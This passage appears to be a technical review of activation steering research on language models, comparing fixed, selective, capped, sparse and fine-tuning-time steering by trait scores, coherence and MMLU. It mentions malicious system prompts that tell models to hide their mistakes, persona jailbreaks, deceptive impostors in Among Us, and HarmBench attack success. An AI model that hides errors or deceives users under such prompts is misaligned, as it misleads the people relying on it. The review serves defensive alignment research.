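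On Qwen2.5 1.5B, it had an average persona score of 77.7, compared with 28.0 for CAA, but on the 7B version the scores were 81.8 and 80.7. These averages include only answers with a coherence score above 40. Shi and colleagues' results table doesn't show how many answers this rule excluded for each method, so a method that made half its answers incoherent could still score well.

### Pushing only the tokens that need it

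Steering harms text quality much less when the method checks where an activation already lies before pushing it. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* compares a fixed push with two methods of this kind on Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.6 27B. A malicious system prompt told the model to hide its mistakes or to be dismissive of distressed users, and steering had to restore honesty or compassion.

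For each trait, the researchers trained a linear probe on answers that the model gave under good and malicious prompts. The probe supplies a direction v̂ of length one and a boundary m between the two groups. An activation's position along the direction is ρ = h·v̂. The three methods use it differently:

- The fixed push ignores ρ and adds αv to every token, where v is as long as the gap between the two group averages.
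- The target method moves every activation with ρ < m to the position μ + ασ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the good examples. It leaves the others alone.
- The mirror method adds 2α(m − ρ) along v̂ to every activation with ρ < m and leaves the others alone. With α = 1, the activation ends up as far above the boundary as it was below.

Suppose that the boundary is at 0, the group averages are −2 and 2, and σ is 0.5. With coefficients of 1, 2 and 1, the three methods move activations as follows:

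| Position before | Fixed push | Target | Mirror |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| −0.5 | 3.5 | 3 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

The fixed push moves the last activation as far as the first, even though the last one was already on the right side. The experiments used much larger coefficients, 24 or 36 for the target method and 3 or 4 for the mirror method. The standard deviation is calculated from averages over whole answers, which vary much less than single tokens, so a target 36 standard deviations above the mean is less extreme than it sounds.

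For each method, the researchers picked the setting with the highest trait score among those that kept at least about 90% of normal coherence. The next table gives the trait score and then the coherence at that setting, both out of 100.

| | Llama, honesty | Llama, compassion | Qwen, honesty | Qwen, compassion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good prompt, no steering | 93, 95 | 81, 94 | 94, 95 | 83, 95 |
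| Malicious prompt, no steering | 24, 94 | 25, 88 | 31, 94 | 20, 91 |
| Fixed push | 75, 89 | 78, 87 | 80, 93 | 71, 95 |
| Target | 77, 87 | 75, 91 | 66, 92 | 77, 95 |
| Mirror | 62, 89 | 71, 95 | 54, 93 | 78, 95 |

The selective methods have no consistent advantage on these scores. For honesty, the fixed push did about as well as the target method on Llama and clearly better than both selective methods on Qwen, with nearly the same coherence.

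The mirror method preserved more of Llama's accuracy than the fixed push on MMLU, a test unrelated to the steered traits. Llama scored 82.2% without steering. Under honesty steering, it scored 78.9% with the mirror method and roughly 69% with the fixed push. Under compassion steering, it scored 82.1% and roughly 75%, respectively. With the target method, it scored 78.3% under compassion steering but only 65.8% under honesty steering, which is worse than with the fixed push. The researchers attribute this to neutral text lying near or below the honesty boundary in Llama, which causes the method to push tokens in ordinary exam questions too. On Qwen, both selective methods stayed within 2.5 points of the unsteered model.

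Since the mirror method also restored less honesty, its better MMLU score could partly reflect gentler steering. A later test on toxicity is clearer. A prompt told Llama to insult people, and the fixed push, target and mirror methods brought its non-toxicity score back to 85, 83 and 79 respectively. The same vectors were then applied to ordinary requests, and a judge compared the answers with the unsteered model's, where a 50% win rate would mean no loss of quality. At the coefficient it needed to correct toxicity, the fixed push won only 6% of the time. The target method won 44% to 51% over its whole range of coefficients, and the mirror method 49% to 53%. For requests that need no correction, the selective methods do seem to improve the trade-off between steering strength and text quality.

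Selective methods also hold up better in long outputs. When fixed steering towards compassion used a coefficient of 4 or more, the average length of Llama's answers rose from about 360 tokens to about 1,000. The limit was 1,024, so many of these answers were probably cut off. The selective methods kept answers at or below their normal length. The increase didn't occur with honesty steering or on Qwen, and it appeared only at coefficients above the 2 used in the main comparison. In ten-turn conversations at a coefficient of 2, however, fixed steering raised the share of repeated four-word sequences within an answer from about 4% to 18% by the ninth turn, while the share stayed level with the mirror method.

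Part of the success in this study may be specific to malicious prompts. The scores above come from steering the tokens of both the prompt and the answer. When the researchers applied the fixed push only to Llama's answer, honesty reached 38 instead of 75. They suggest that steering the prompt weakens the malicious instruction before the answer begins, which wouldn't help when there is no such instruction.

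The honesty vector also worked in settings it was not built for. On MASK, a benchmark that tests whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure, it raised Llama's share of honest answers from 53.6% to between 75.5% and 81.2%, depending on the method. In the game Among Us, in which impostors win by deceiving the crew, steering the impostors towards honesty raised the crew's win rate from 49% to 95% with the target method and 80% with the mirror method. The researchers say the crew won more because the impostors were more honest, not because they played worse, since neither method caused a measurable loss of ability. But the target method had lowered Llama's MMLU accuracy by 16 points with this vector, so only the mirror result is good evidence for their explanation.

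Checking each activation adds almost no computation, and generation took about 61 milliseconds per token with or without steering. The selective methods can use any direction, supervised or not, but they need a sensible boundary, which here came from the labels.

### Setting the boundary from ordinary behaviour

*The Assistant Axis* (2026) takes its boundary from the model's usual range of activations. The axis is a direction that separates a model's default assistant character from other characters it can play. The method, activation capping, replaces h with

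h′ = h − min(h·v − τ, 0) v

where v is the axis, scaled to length one, and τ is the threshold. If an activation's position along the axis is 0.5 and τ is 2, the formula raises it to 2. An activation already above 2 stays where it is. The best threshold was the 25th percentile of positions over a large set of answers, some in the assistant's own character and some in other roles. The researchers capped eight of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and sixteen of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

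They tested capping on 1,100 jailbreaks that give the model a harmful character to play. The rate of harmful answers fell by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. They chose the layers and threshold using results from these same tests, so the trade-off might be slightly worse on new prompts. Their trade-off plot compares capping only with other capping settings, so it doesn't show whether capping beats a fixed push. The persona experiments of Izawa and colleagues also showed that scores on benchmarks like these can hold steady while ordinary writing gets worse.

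The most direct evidence that variable steering strength moves the curve comes from Heyman and Vandeputte, whose method learns how strongly to steer each activation. They steered three models towards the personas and compared trait scores at a coherence of exactly 80. The last two rows of the table use the same kind of training.

| Vector | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
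| Difference in means, fixed strength | 46.1 | 49.8 | 74.8 |
| Trained vector, fixed strength | 78.1 | 87.9 | 73.5 |
| Trained vector, variable strength | 91.8 | 99.1 | 87.2 |

Variable strength added 11 to 14 points on every model without any loss of coherence. Training the vector added more than 30 points on the two Llama models but nothing on Qwen. When Heyman and Vandeputte instead compared the methods at the level of coherence that prompting reaches, the trained vector with fixed strength scored 50.5 on Qwen, compared with 34.8 for difference in means. The value of training on Qwen therefore depended on how much loss of coherence was acceptable. The method trains the vector and the strength together, so it cannot be applied to an existing vector as the trained coefficients of Hsu and colleagues can.

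### Steering a random subset of tokens

Steering only some tokens is another way to disturb the model less. *A Coin Flip Per Token* tests this by steering each token with probability p, so p = 1 is ordinary steering and p = 0.5 steers about half the tokens. A second version decides at random, once per text, whether to steer all of the first 32 or 64 tokens or none. The steering vector combines the ten SAE features whose average activations differ most between 300 examples of the target and 300 controls.

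On Llama 3.1 8B, steering half the tokens achieved over 95% of the reduction in toxicity that came from steering all of them. For fear and sadness, it took about 70% of the tokens to achieve over three quarters of the full effect. The researchers conclude that steering every token is largely unnecessary. Their figures for Gemma 2 2B are less favourable:

| p | Reduction in toxicity | Gain in fear |
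|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.122 | 0.012 |
| 0.3 | 0.193 | 0.055 |
| 0.5 | 0.237 | 0.108 |
| 0.7 | 0.252 | 0.165 |
| 0.9 | 0.263 | 0.251 |

Using p = 0.5 gives 90% of the effect of p = 0.9 for toxicity but only 43% for fear, which is less than the reduction in steered tokens would suggest. The toxicity result may only mean that the coefficient was higher than necessary. The researchers chose the coefficient at p = 1, as the strongest setting before the text deteriorated sharply, and kept it for every p.

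Steering fewer tokens damaged the text less, but a smaller coefficient on every token would do the same. The researchers don't plot the two options against each other. They found that the best coefficient tends to rise as p falls, and they describe coefficient and frequency as substitutes. This suggests that sparse steering mostly amounts to weaker steering along the same trade-off between steering effect and text quality.

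Steering only some of the tokens could even give a worse trade-off than steering all of them. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that the loss on ordinary text grows with α² when the steering coefficient α is small. Suppose the damage from each steered token were also proportional to α². A coefficient of 2 on half the tokens would then do an average damage of 2, while a coefficient of 1 on all of them would do an average damage of 1, even though the average coefficient is the same. Sparse steering would need some other benefit to make up for this. For instance, the unsteered tokens might help the model recover, because attention also draws on their activations.

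The second version provides weak evidence that the position of the steered tokens matters. With a 32-token window and p = 0.9, the program steered 27% of Gemma's tokens and reduced toxicity by 0.230, while randomly steering 29% of the tokens reduced it by 0.193. This difference is small enough that it could be due to chance, and random steering did slightly better at some other settings.

### Norm restoration, clamping and the repetition penalty

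The coin-flip experiments also use three guards against damage, which apply to full steering as well:

- Norm restoration rescales the steered activation to the length it had before.
- Clamping keeps the activation's position along the steering vector between 0 and 40.
- A repetition penalty makes tokens that have already occurred in the text less likely.

Suppose the activation is (3, 4), which has length 5, and the push is (5, 0). The result is (8, 4), which has length 8.9, and norm restoration shrinks it back to length 5, giving about (4.5, 2.2). The first entry has risen by 1.5 instead of 5, and the second has fallen from 4 to 2.2 although the push didn't change it. Restoration therefore weakens both the push and the rest of the activation. The model normalises the activation before the next part of the network uses it, so that part would receive the same numbers with or without restoration.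 But the model also adds the outputs of later layers to the activation, and those outputs have more weight when the activation is shorter.

In an ablation on Gemma 2 2B, the researchers switched all three guards on and off together. The guards lowered perplexity from about 82 to 30 and repetition to about a third. All the other experiments used the guards for every method, so the improvement from steering fewer tokens is in addition to this one.

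The ablation doesn't test the guards one at a time, so the repetition penalty alone could explain much of the fall in repetition, and it would have reduced repetition even without steering. The ablation also reports only perplexity and repetition, not toxicity, so it doesn't show whether the guards weaken the intended effect. The researchers write that they don't, because both versions apply the same steering signal, but norm restoration shrinks that signal. The guards may improve the trade-off between steering effect and text quality, or they may just make the steering weaker. The guards and the coin flip need no labels and work with any vector, although these experiments used only vectors derived from labelled examples.

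### Steering during fine-tuning

Persona vectors offer a way to avoid steering during generation. Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues introduced them in 2025 as directions for character traits such as sycophancy. An automated pipeline compares answers that show a trait with answers that don't, and a judge scores the steered text for the trait and for coherence. A user can also subtract the vector during generation to suppress the trait. Izawa and colleagues point out that the original work focused on suppression, which they found preserves coherence better.

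The alternative, preventative steering, adds the vector during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. If the fine-tuning data are full of made-up facts, for example, ordinary fine-tuning would change the weights so that the model makes up facts too. When the vector already produces that behaviour during training, the weights need to change less, so the model should hallucinate less once the vector is removed. Chen and Arditi recommended this approach because it preserved MMLU accuracy.

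*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) tested both approaches on Qwen2.5 7B and 14B and Llama 3.1 8B, with coefficients from 0 to 3. With preventative steering, coherence stayed level or rose slightly, and MMLU accuracy varied by at most 2.1 points for any model and trait. But the method only partly suppressed the traits. Fine-tuning on the trait data without steering raised trait expression to between 89% and 100%. With preventative steering at a coefficient of 3, trait expression was still 28% to 76% for sycophancy and 70% to 95% for hallucination.

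Subtracting the vector during generation brought trait expression below 6% on every model. Coherence stayed above 89% except for hallucination on Llama, where it fell to 40% at the highest coefficient. Tang and colleagues applied subtraction to the original models, which expressed the traits only 4% to 34% of the time to begin with, so these results don't show that it works better than preventative steering and can't be plotted on the same trade-off curve. Preventative steering protects the text because no vector is applied during generation, but it only helps someone who is fine-tuning a model anyway. In principle it should work with any vector that induces the unwanted trait, but these tests used only persona vectors.

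The models' handling of harmful requests also changed substantially, although coherence and MMLU scores stayed stable. In the hallucination runs, the success rate of attacks from the HarmBench test set fell from 61% to 22% on Llama and from 72% to 4% on the smaller Qwen model as the coefficient rose to 3. Much of this drop may only reverse damage from the fine-tuning data, since attacks succeeded far more often after training on hallucinations than after training on sycophancy. The changes in the sycophancy runs were mostly smaller, and their direction depended on the safety test. On Qwen2.5 14B, attack success on HarmBench was 48% at both the start and the end, while compliance with unsafe requests from another test, XSTest, rose from 42% to 59%. Tang and colleagues ran each setting only once, so some of the smaller differences may be noise.
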